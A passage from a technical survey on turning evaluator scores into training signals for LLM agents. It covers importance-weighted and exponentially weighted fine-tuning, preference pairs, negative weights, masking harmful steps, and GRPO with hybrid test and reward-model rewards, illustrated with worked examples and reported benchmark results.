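This requires that the data-generating model could have produced any run the policy can produce. For any positive number, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. If no reward is negative, it follows that

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\bigl[R(\tau)\,(1 + \log u(\tau))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[R(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau)] + C,$$

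where $C$ doesn't depend on the policy. If $R$ is 1 for accepted runs and 0 for the rest, the remaining average covers only the accepted runs. Maximising it is the same as minimising the loss in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Since $R$ is the evaluator's verdict, the bound concerns how often the evaluator would accept the policy's runs, and not how often those runs are truly good.

The two sides of $u \ge 1 + \log u$ are equal only when $u = 1$. At $u = 2$ the gap is 0.31, and at $u = 10$ it is 6.7. When training starts from the model that generated the data, every ratio is 1 and the bound is exact. As the policy moves away from the data, the ratios spread out and the bound loosens.

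Qin and Springenberg show the effect with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the right lever always does. A model that picks each lever equally often generates the data, with an average reward of 0.75. Filtering keeps only the successes, of which a third are left pulls and two thirds are right pulls. A policy trained on them copies those proportions and gets an average reward of about 0.83, although always pulling right would give 1.

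The bound explains why training stops there. It equals 0.79 for the trained policy, slightly below the true value. It is minus infinity for a policy that always pulls right, because that policy gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data, and the bound includes the logarithm of that probability. The loss therefore keeps the policy from dropping any behaviour that succeeded in the data, even an unreliable one.

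### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution $q$ and apply the same inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$:

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{q(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right)\right].$$

The bound is exact when $q$ equals the policy. In practice, $q$ is a slightly older copy of the policy, and each accepted run gets the weight $q(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$. Runs therefore count for more when they are more likely under $q$ than under $\mu$.

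In the lever example, suppose training fits the weighted data exactly before each update of $q$. The odds of pulling right start at 2 to 1 after ordinary fine-tuning and double with every update, to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1. The average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and then 0.94 without new data, and it approaches 1 as the updates continue.

The same process would amplify an evaluator's mistakes. If the filter wrongly accepted left pulls twice as often as right pulls, the odds of pulling the left lever would double. As described earlier, repeated rounds of generating and filtering runs spread a judge's bias toward confident summaries. Importance weighting can have a similar effect on a single fixed data set.

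The weights can also become extreme, because a run's ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If the policy makes each of 10,000 tokens 0.1 per cent more likely, the run's weight is about 22,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip each token's contribution and scale down the total.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning examples. The following table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

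| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 94.8% |

The largest gain on AIME 2024 is three of 30 problems, and the gain on GPQA is seven of 198 questions. Most of the comparison scores come from an earlier paper, and the model that wrote the examples was not available, so the starting model stood in for $\mu$. The results are encouraging, but they don't test the theory closely, and none of them involve agents.

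Weights that change with the policy can also make training unstable. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that weights each example by the policy's current probability of producing it. Examples the model already finds likely get more weight, which makes them likelier still, so training depends on fewer and fewer examples. On maths, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 27.8, compared with 16.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples. On medical questions, it lowered another model's score from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4. With an added penalty for drifting from the original model, the scores were 28.8 on maths and 42.0 on medical questions.

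Clipping is another way to limit drift. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a token stops contributing to training once its probability is more than 28 per cent above its value in a recent copy of the model. The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a slightly higher maths average (48.0, compared with 47.0 with clipping), but it lowered the model's score for following instructions from 73.9 to 54.4, while clipping lowered it only to 73.0. This matters for agents, which have to keep following instructions about tools and output formats while they learn new tasks.

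### Exponential weights

So far, the evaluator has only decided which runs get a positive weight. A graded score can also set the size of the weight, and a common choice is

$$w(\tau) = e^{s(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $s$ is the evaluator's score and $\beta$ controls how much a difference in scores matters. With $\beta = 0.2$, a run that scores 0.2 higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight.

This formula comes from finding the distribution over runs that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the distribution's KL divergence from the data. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) The solution multiplies each run's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, and fine-tuning with these weights trains the policy to match it. The same formula gives the selection probabilities in soft best-of-N.

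Applied with $\beta = 0.2$ to the earlier four runs, it gives these shares of the total weight:

| Run | Truth | Evaluator 1: score | Share of weight | Evaluator 2: score | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.9 | 60% | 0.9 | 49% |
| B | good | 0.8 | 37% | 0.3 | 2% |
| C | bad | 0.2 | 2% | 0.8 | 30% |
| D | bad | 0.1 | 1% | 0.7 | 18% |

The bad runs get about 3 per cent of the total weight with evaluator 1's scores, about 48 per cent with evaluator 2's, and 50 per cent with equal weights. Evaluator 2's scores therefore barely improve the data, and they almost remove the good run B.

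Uneven weights also reduce the number of runs that effectively count, which is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of runs, and if one run has all the weight, it is 1.

| β | Evaluator 1: effective runs | Bad share of weight | Evaluator 2: effective runs | Bad share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 33% | 3.8 | 53% |
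| 0.5 | 2.9 | 20% | 3.5 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.7 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | under 1% | 1.3 | 13% |

A very large $\beta$ weights all runs almost equally, and as $\beta$ gets very small, almost all the weight goes to the run with the highest score. Lowering $\beta$ eventually helps even with evaluator 2, but only because the run it scores highest happens to be good. If that run were a failure that evaluator 2 had scored too high, a small $\beta$ would train almost entirely on that failure.

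Adding a constant to every score does not change the shares. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer can easily correct a uniform scaling error by adjusting $\beta$. Differences between tasks are a bigger problem. If runs of an easy task score around 0.9 and runs of a hard one around 0.3, then with $\beta = 0.2$ each easy run gets about 20 times the weight of a hard one. Dividing each weight by the total for its task prevents this.

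### Preference pairs

Positive weights can only make the model imitate some runs more than others. To push it away from a run, a developer can pair that run with a better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Agent Q used on pairs of actions, maximises $\log \sigma(m)$ for each pair, where

$$m = \lambda \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\mu(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\mu(\tau^-)}\right], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

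Here $\tau^+$ is the preferred run, $\tau^-$ is the other run, $\lambda$ is a constant and $\mu$ is a reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training. In the gradient, the preferred run has weight $\lambda\sigma(-m)$ and the other run has weight $-\lambda\sigma(-m)$. Both weights start with magnitude $\lambda/2$ and shrink toward zero as the policy learns to separate the two runs.

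Because the objective depends only on the relative likelihood of the two runs, it can improve even as the policy produces the preferred run less often. For example, $m$ rises if the preferred run becomes half as likely and the other a tenth as likely. Developers often add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred run to prevent it from becoming less likely.

An evaluator's mistakes also do more damage when its scores are used to build preference pairs than when they are used to filter runs. A false positive in a filter adds one bad run to the training data, while a reversed pair trains the model to make a bad run more likely and a good run less likely. Evaluator 2 reverses two of the four good-bad pairs in the example, so training on all four would teach the model to prefer the good run in two pairs and the bad run in the other two.

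Training on pairs of whole agent runs penalizes too many steps, since most steps in the losing run may have been fine. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for steps in failed runs where a different action leads to success. It confirms the changed outcome before pairing the two actions, then trains on these pairs with DPO. Each pair therefore has direct evidence that the choice mattered, but getting that evidence requires continuing the run from every step tested.

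### Why negative weights can destabilise training

A simpler way to use failures is to give successful runs a weight of +1 and failed runs a weight of −1, without pairing them. The objective is then

$$\sum_{\tau\ \text{good}} \mu(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau) - \sum_{\tau\ \text{bad}} \mu(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau).$$

Unlike the first sum, the second can increase without limit. Lowering a failed run's probability from one in a million to one in a billion improves the objective by as much as lowering it from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of a run that the policy would already almost never produce, which distorts the rest of the model. The earlier lower bound doesn't apply to the second sum either, because multiplying $u \ge 1 + \log u$ by a negative reward reverses the inequality.

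The problem mostly corrects itself in reinforcement learning with fresh runs, because a run with a tiny probability is rarely sampled again. Training on a fixed data set, however, repeats that run in every pass.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, propose a remedy called TOPR, which reduces the weight of a failed run as the policy stops producing it:

$$w(\tau) = \begin{cases} R(\tau) & \text{if } R(\tau) \ge 0 \\ \min\left(1,\ \dfrac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right) R(\tau) & \text{if } R(\tau) < 0. \end{cases}$$

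If the policy is a tenth as likely to produce a failed run as the model that generated it, the run's weight falls from −1 to −0.1. This scaling gives the objective an upper limit. Successful runs keep their full weight, so the policy can still learn from those to which it assigns low probability.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by training Llama 3 8B on 16 of its own answers to each training problem. With plain weights of +1 and −1, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and most of the outputs were unusable by the end. DPO and training only on correct answers were both stable, but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

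The balance between successes and failures mattered as well. A developer can adjust it by subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward. If a share $p$ of the runs succeeds, successes then carry this share of the total weight:

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}.$$

With equal numbers of successes and failures, $c = 0.6$ gives successes a weight of 0.4 and failures a weight of −1.6, so $\tilde p$ is 20 per cent. Accuracy was highest when $\tilde p$ was between 10 and 20 per cent, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems.

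That result depends on accurate labels. Checking a number against a known answer rarely goes wrong, but many of the agent-written verifiers in VerifierBench rejected every valid solution to their task. Giving 80 to 90 per cent of the weight to valid solutions mislabelled as failures would train the model to avoid correct solutions.

The method may also have little effect on long agent runs. If each of a failed run's 10,000 tokens becomes 0.1 per cent less likely, the ratio falls to about 0.00005, and the run stops affecting training almost at once. Le Roux and colleagues used only answers from the model they were training, and they expect numerical difficulties with data from a different model.

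### Masking the harmful steps of failed runs

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning uses no negative weights. Slinko and colleagues keep the failed runs but mask the steps in them that a critic labels harmful, giving those steps a weight of 0. All other steps, including harmful ones in successful runs, get a weight of 1. They tested this on the same teacher runs as in their filtering comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic. The critic had to sketch the shortest correct solution, compare each step of the run with it, and label the step good, unnecessary or harmful. They did not tell the critic whether the run had succeeded.

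The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each trained model solved, averaged over seven evaluation runs, and the share it solved in at least one run.

| Training data | Solved on average | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failed runs, masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successful runs (filtering) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| All 10,000 runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
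| All 10,000, failed runs masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| All 10,000, both kinds masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Masking the failed runs gave the best average, 3.7 points above training on the same runs without masks and 1.3 points above filtering. Compared with filtering, it didn't increase the share of issues solved at least once, so any advantage came from solving issues more reliably. Labelling the 5,000 failed runs cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

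In a labelled sample, the critic found only 28 per cent of the harmful steps, and only 60 per cent of the steps it flagged were harmful. In the full data set, it masked 7.1 per cent of the steps in failed runs. If the same rates hold there, masking reduced the share of harmful steps in the training data from those runs only slightly, from about 15 to 12 per cent.

Masking could still have helped because the critic's mistakes did little damage. Wrongly masking a good step loses one example out of many, and missing a harmful step leaves the data no worse than before. The critic may also have found the most blatant errors, which probably do the most harm. Masking also kept about 93 per cent of the steps in 5,000 runs by a strong teacher, all of which filtering discarded. Training on the failed runs alone had produced most of the student's improvement, so this extra data may explain much of masking's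 advantage over filtering.

The lead over filtering is also small compared with the noise. Two evaluation runs of the same model can differ by up to 4.8 points, so Slinko and colleagues averaged seven runs. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1.3-point lead is 0.4 to 2.3 points, but it appears to cover only this evaluation noise. Retraining with a different random seed changed the averaged score by a mean of 1.1 points. If such changes follow a normal distribution, two models trained with the same recipe would differ by 1.3 points or more about a third of the time. The 3.7-point gain over unmasked data is much harder to explain by chance. But when Slinko and colleagues trained several models on failed runs alone, masking added only about 1.1 points, so 3.7 may overstate the effect.

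### When masking successful runs helps

Masking flagged steps in the successful runs as well lowered the result from 32.2 to 29.4 per cent, below filtering alone, even though the critic flagged only 4.1 per cent of the steps in those runs as harmful. One likely reason is that a larger share of these flags were false, as would happen if the critic flags good steps at a constant rate and successful runs contain fewer real errors. The critic's instructions also classed opening an irrelevant file as harmful, but looking in the wrong place and moving on is a normal part of finding a bug. Some of the drop may be chance, since retraining alone could produce a gap this large, though that is unlikely.

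Other results show that masking steps in successful runs can work. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on 14,100 successful runs and 4,000 failed runs that had at least found the right file. They used a text search for error messages to find and mask steps where a command or tool call had failed. They left steps unmasked when the error came from reproducing the bug or running tests, because the agent often needs to see a failing test at that point.

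Masking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2 to 42.2 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 50.4 to 52.6. Without the other change to training, which introduced easier tasks first, masking added 2.4 and 3.0 points. The four gains are similar in size, which makes them more convincing than a single result, but each is only 10 to 15 of the 500 issues. *Let It Flow* (2025) uses a similar rule for the coding agent ROME, giving zero weight to any turn whose tool call failed.

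These rules catch fewer kinds of mistakes than a critic does, because they miss wrong edits that run without an error. But they take almost no compute, and they mask only steps that failed.

A strong judge that knows the environment can also do this well. When Hsieh and colleagues removed the rejected steps from successful runs, their model improved on AppWorld, and its score on AutomationBench rose from 7.6 to 11.1 per cent. However, when they also kept the failed runs and relied on the judge alone to remove bad steps, the AppWorld score was 49.0 per cent, lower than the 52.4 per cent from ordinary filtering.

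Slinko and colleagues found the opposite for failed runs, probably again because the runs came from a different source. Hsieh and colleagues used the weaker model's own failures, while Slinko and colleagues used a stronger teacher's.

### Choosing between kinds of weights

Run-level weights are safer when the evaluator is a reliable test of the final result. They need only one label per run, and such a test doesn't score individual steps. Step-level weights are more useful when runs are long, successes are rare and the failed runs come from a stronger model. Masking failed tool calls is a good place to start because it needs no judge. A critic's labels need to be checked separately on steps from successful and failed runs, since the same critic can improve training on one kind and harm it on the other.

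The case for graded weights is strongest when the scores are accurate. Qin and Springenberg tested them on simulated robots, using true rewards as scores. They kept the top 10 per cent of runs and counted a run twice if it was in the top 5 per cent and three times if it was in the top 2 per cent. On data of mixed quality, this raised the average score for all three robots, from 35.1 to 39.3, from 79.0 to 84.9 and from 58.8 to 66.2. On data from expert policies, where the runs were all similarly good, it made almost no difference.

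An LLM judge's scores are much less precise, and Slinko and colleagues did not test weights between 0 and 1. One advantage of graded weights with an imprecise judge is that they avoid a sharp threshold. A filter set at 0.5 keeps a run scored 0.51 and discards one scored 0.49, while exponential weights with $\beta = 0.2$ differ by only about 10 per cent between the two. But if the judge can barely separate good runs from bad ones, finer distinctions within its scores are mostly noise, and weighting by them reduces the effective number of runs for no benefit.

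To test whether the scores help, a developer can shuffle the weights among the runs of each task and train a second model. Shuffling keeps the effective number of runs the same, so if the real weights consistently do better, the advantage must come from the evaluator's scores. Results vary so much between training seeds that the comparison needs several models of each kind.

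## Using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning

Filtering and weighting change how much a model learns from existing runs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new runs after each update and the evaluator scores those too, so the evaluator's mistakes affect which runs it scores next. Most agent developers use GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the dominant baseline, or a close variant.

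### One training step

A step of GRPO goes as follows:

1. The policy makes $G$ runs at one task. Golubev and colleagues used ten and Shum and colleagues 16.
2. The evaluator gives each run a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm computes each run's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

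4. The update makes every token the agent wrote more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Text that came from the environment doesn't count.
5. Clipping limits the change for each token, as in proximal supervised fine-tuning.

The following table applies the subtraction to the earlier example of four runs.

| Run | Truth | Evaluator 1: score | Minus mean | Evaluator 2: score | Minus mean |
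|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.225 |
| B | good | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.375 |
| C | bad | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | +0.125 |
| D | bad | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | +0.025 |

Evaluator 2 ranks the right run first, so it would work as well as evaluator 1 for choosing the best of the four. But using its scores as a reward penalizes a good run and reinforces two bad ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because evaluator 2's scores are closer together. Run B's advantage becomes −1.65, the largest in magnitude in either group.

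All the tokens in a run get the same advantage, so training on failed runs makes the useful steps that Slinko and colleagues found in them less likely, along with the mistakes. Comparing runs in groups reduces this problem. If a passing run and a failing run both begin by searching for the same function, one makes that search more likely and the other makes it less likely, so the effects partly cancel. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains on a single run per task and so lacks this cancellation. It tests a version that limits learning from a failed run to the tokens where the policy was least certain.

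### Groups that teach nothing

With a pass/fail reward, a group in which every run passes or every run fails has no differences to learn from, and all its advantages are zero. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

In a group of eight runs of the same task, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 6 per cent at a success rate of 30 per cent, but 66 per cent at a success rate of either 5 or 95 per cent. The share of such groups changes during training as tasks become easy for the policy. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), it rose from 26–29 per cent at the start to 61–70 per cent at the end. Golubev and colleagues dropped such groups, and for their second stage of training they also removed tasks whose success rate had reached two thirds and tasks the agent had never solved.

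In mixed groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare outcomes. If one run in ten passes on a hard task, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −0.33. If nine in ten pass on an easy task, each passing run gets +0.33. The passing runs therefore have the same total weight on both tasks, whereas a filter would keep one example of the hard task and nine of the easy one.

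False positives on hard tasks get the same boost. Suppose the agent has virtually no chance of completing a task and the evaluator's false positive rate is 0.1. A group of ten runs then contains exactly one accepted run 39 per cent of the time, and that failed run gets the full advantage of +3.

### SWE-RM

A graded score can distinguish between runs that all passed or all failed, which is one reason to use a reward model. Shum and colleagues found with their coding reward model, SWE-RM, that how well a reward model chooses among runs is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Choosing among candidates with two early versions, A and B, raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points respectively. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with A but became unstable and collapsed with B.

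Version A's AUC was 0.095 higher than version B's, and its calibration error was a third as large. Like evaluator 2, B often gave low scores to successful runs and high scores to failed ones. Both versions were trained on 20,000 runs, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several models and task collections, while B's had four failures for every success and came from one other model and one task collection.

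Both AUC and calibration differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the collapse. Shum and colleagues argue that calibrated scores leave the average update unbiased, but calibration alone can't ensure that. If half the runs are good, a model that scores every run 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives every run an advantage of zero. The ordering of runs within a task is probably more important than calibration, because subtracting the group's mean removes any error the runs share.

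The final SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and learned from about 100,000 runs. Several choices about its data mattered:

- **Amount.** A version trained on 500 runs had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the version trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 runs, choosing among more candidates could lower the success rate. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 helped selection little but separated good and bad runs more clearly.
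- **Balance.** On runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, two successes per failure gave an AUC of 0.805 and a calibration error of 0.080. One success per eight failures gave 0.778 and 0.349.
- **Source.** Mixing runs by the Qwen models with runs by Claude Sonnet 4 gave a calibration error of 0.033 on the same test, compared with 0.148 for Qwen runs alone and 0.113 for Claude runs alone.
- **Length.** A reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5 per cent of the runs in full, while one that took 128,000 could read 99.5 per cent.

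For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole runs instead of single tokens. They added SWE-RM's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to the test result:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finished but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish.} \end{cases}$$

The agent trained with this hybrid reward solved 54.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 per cent for the agent trained on test results alone. With only test results as the reward, the agent improved slowly at first and plateaued early. Using only SWE-RM's score gave fast early progress but a weaker final result, probably because nothing corrected SWE-RM's mistakes. The next table shows the trained agents' scores on other benchmarks, in per cent.

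| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid's 3-point lead over tests alone on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks, and each task was attempted only once, so the lead could be due to chance. The hybrid also led on all four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points, which makes a lucky evaluation less likely but doesn't rule out a lucky training run. The damage from the poorly calibrated model is much clearer. That model was a third early version, trained on only 5,000 runs, and it also had a lower AUC, although it chose among candidates about as well.

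### Combining tests with a judge

The hybrid reward works because a passing run never gets a lower reward than a failing one, whatever scores the reward model gives them. With evaluator 2's scores, the four runs get rewards of 1.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 1.175, so the differences from the mean are +0.725 and +0.125 for the good runs and −0.375 and −0.475 for the bad ones. Accurate tests have corrected the sign of the difference for all three runs that evaluator 2 got wrong.

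A larger weight on the score would undo this. If the reward were the test result plus twice the score, run C would get 1.6, the same as run B. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) warns against weighted sums in which a judge's score can make up for failed tests. It recommends using execution as the main basis for the reward and letting execution results determine whether other scores count, for instance by adding a quality score only to runs that pass.

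How small the weight should be depends on the group. Let the reward be the test result (0 or 1) plus $\lambda s$, and let $k$ of the $G$ runs pass. Every passing run is certain to have a positive advantage, and every failing run a negative one, if

$$\lambda < \frac{\min(k,\; G-k)}{G-1}.$$

With 16 runs, the limit on the judge's weight is 0.53 if eight pass and 0.07 if only one does. These limits assume the scores are as misleading as possible, so a fairly accurate judge can have more weight. An AUC close to 0.5 is a reason to keep the weight near the limit.

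A small $\lambda$ doesn't limit the judge's influence in groups where every run fails. The rewards then differ only because of the judge's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even tiny differences. Four failed runs with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or by skipping groups whose scores barely differ.

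For these groups, the judge also has to distinguish failed runs that nearly succeeded from those that were far from succeeding, which AUC doesn't measure. Before adding a judge's score to the reward for failed runs, a developer should check the score on failures alone, for example by comparing it with the share of tests each run passed.

Whether to combine the two depends mainly on what is wrong with the tests:

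- If the tests are accurate but most groups all pass or all fail, adding a small graded score lets the policy learn from more groups.
- If the tests accept bad work, the judge can serve as a veto on passing runs, as it did for Beam.
- If the tests reject good work, the hybrid formula helps little, because a rejected good run still can't score above a run that passes. Repairing the tests comes first.
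- If there are no tests, the evaluator has to work alone, and its accuracy on the policy's own runs matters most.

For the last case, *SWE-World* (2026) argues that scores based on a single YES or NO token are hard to interpret and can be distorted by long, noisy runs. Its reward model instead writes a simulated test report for the final patch and then gives a reward of 0 or 1. The report is easier to check than a single-token score, but with a binary reward, all the runs in a group can again get the same reward, which leaves no training signal.

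### Whether reward beats filtering

Reinforcement learning takes more resources than filtering and exposes the policy to more of the evaluator's errors, so it needs to produce a better model to be worth using. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly little difference between the two on maths. Its filtering method used the current model to sample four answers to each of 1,024 problems, trained the model on the correct ones and repeated the process with the updated model. With clipping and a correction for slightly outdated samples, this method reached an average accuracy of 56.1 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 56.3 per cent for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, filtering reached 27.6 per cent and GRPO 28.4 per cent.

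Xiong and colleagues then examined why GRPO outperforms a plain policy gradient that gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. Dropping the problems where every answer was wrong brought the largest improvement, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They think all-wrong problems probably produce noisy, misleading updates that can dominate training. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, because subtracting the mean sets their rewards to zero. However, subtracting the mean on its own didn't improve the model's reward, which fits their explanation poorly.

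Training only on correct answers was faster for about the first 100 rounds and then slowed. The model's answers had become much less varied, which left fewer new approaches to discover. Learning from failures seems to slow this narrowing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, as developers commonly use it, amounts to repeated filtered fine-tuning.

Chaudhry reached a different result with a more common form of filtering, which draws all its samples from the starting model in one round. The study compared this with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 counting problems. Both methods used 19,200 samples and the same answer checker, but only filtering had its settings tuned, over 27 runs for the three sets of training problems. On problems of mixed difficulty, the untrained model scored 67.3 per cent, filtering 69.6 and GRPO 78.8. GRPO led filtering by 8 to 11 points across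 the three sets.

Most of the gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0 per cent of them, while models trained on filtered answers solved at most 29.7 per cent and models trained with GRPO solved up to 58.0 per cent. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept by filtering were for hard problems, so limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap.

The two studies are compatible if training on fresh samples helps. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples in every round. When Chaudhry filtered in three rounds instead of one, the model gained 3.2 points, about 30 per cent of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on those problems. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, but it also learned from wrong answers and used a higher learning rate, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Neither study involved agents.

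The evidence from agents favours reinforcement learning, but no comparison gives both methods the same compute. For Golubev and colleagues' coding agent, reinforcement learning after filtering nearly doubled pass@1. It also raised the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts from 43.0 to 58.4 per cent, so the improvement went beyond greater consistency on tasks the agent could already solve. The gain in *SWE-Master* was smaller, from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter agent. When the developers chose among eight runs per task, reinforcement learning made little difference, raising the score only from 70.2 to 70.8 per cent.

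What agents learn may explain why they benefit more than models that answer counting problems. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the next actions of a 4-billion-parameter model and its GRPO-trained version in identical situations. The trained version's action was better in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a coding task and 42.8 per cent in a grid-navigation game. Right after a planted mistake, it was better in 67.3 per cent of situations in the coding task and 65.7 per cent in the game. When both versions continued from the same mistakes in the coding task, the trained one succeeded in 38.5 per cent of attempts and the original in 22.9 per cent.

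Small gains in reliability compound over many steps. An agent that handles each of 20 steps correctly 70 per cent of the time finishes fewer than one run in 1,000 without a mistake, while at 90 per cent it finishes about one in eight. Filtering may teach less of this reliability, since it can discard the examples of recovery that *Terminal Agents* considers important. However, Zhu and colleagues compared the trained agent with its starting model, not with one trained on filtered runs, so their results don't show that filtering would fail to teach the same reliability.

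They also found that the trained agents' advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the agents had few turns. In the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. An agent that relies on fixing its mistakes later is a poor choice for irreversible actions such as payments. Their remedy, BudgetMix RL, varies the number of turns allowed during training and improved results at both small and large turn limits.

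Too much training on filtered runs can hinder the reinforcement learning that follows. *T²PO* (2026) filters the model's own runs and trains on them for a single pass, which reduces malformed actions. Further passes lowered the training loss but weakened the model's reasoning and hindered later reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding unfinished runs

Long runs take a lot of time and compute to reach a final test result. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops each run after 40 steps and has a judge predict from the unfinished work whether the run would have succeeded. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol compares earlier runs of each task with their test results and writes a rubric for that task. The items might include whether the agent reproduced the bug or checked its edit. Fitting the items' weights to the test results raised the rubrics' accuracy on held-out pairs of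 runs from 66.4 to 72.9 per cent.

During training, the judge scores all the unfinished runs in a group with the same rubric. Each run's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, not divided by the standard deviation. If the judge finds the runs too similar to compare, or their scores barely differ, the pipeline discards the group and samples another.

The scores don't have to be true probabilities. If $V(h)$ is the chance that unfinished run $h$ will succeed, it is enough that

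$$s(h) = V(h) + b,$$

where $b$ is the same for the whole group, because subtracting the mean removes it.

On SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training, the method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 44.5 to 51.6 per cent, averaged over three ways of splitting the benchmark. Training on complete runs with test rewards reached 49.7 per cent. Early scoring used 52.7 per cent fewer tokens during training, including the judge's. A third version finished every run and used the test result but trained only on the first 40 steps. It reached 49.8 per cent, so the advantage came from the scores rather than from leaving out the later steps.

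The judge agreed with the tests on only 60.9 per cent of pairs in which one run passed and the other failed. Part of the disagreement is unavoidable, since the outcome also depends on what happens after step 40. If two unfinished runs have success chances of 60 and 40 per cent, and only one passes, even a perfect predictor would pick the right one only 69 per cent of the time. The judge's scores also provided a training signal in more groups. With test rewards, 34.3 per cent of groups had identical results, while the judge's pipeline discarded only 9.9 per cent.

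The 1.9-point lead is modest, and the confidence intervals cover evaluation noise but not differences between training runs. Each split had only 250 training tasks, and test rewards had stopped helping early, which favours a denser reward. The token count also leaves out the earlier runs, their tests and the writing of the rubrics. The method still needs tests, but it runs them before training instead of during it.

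### A critic trained against the policy

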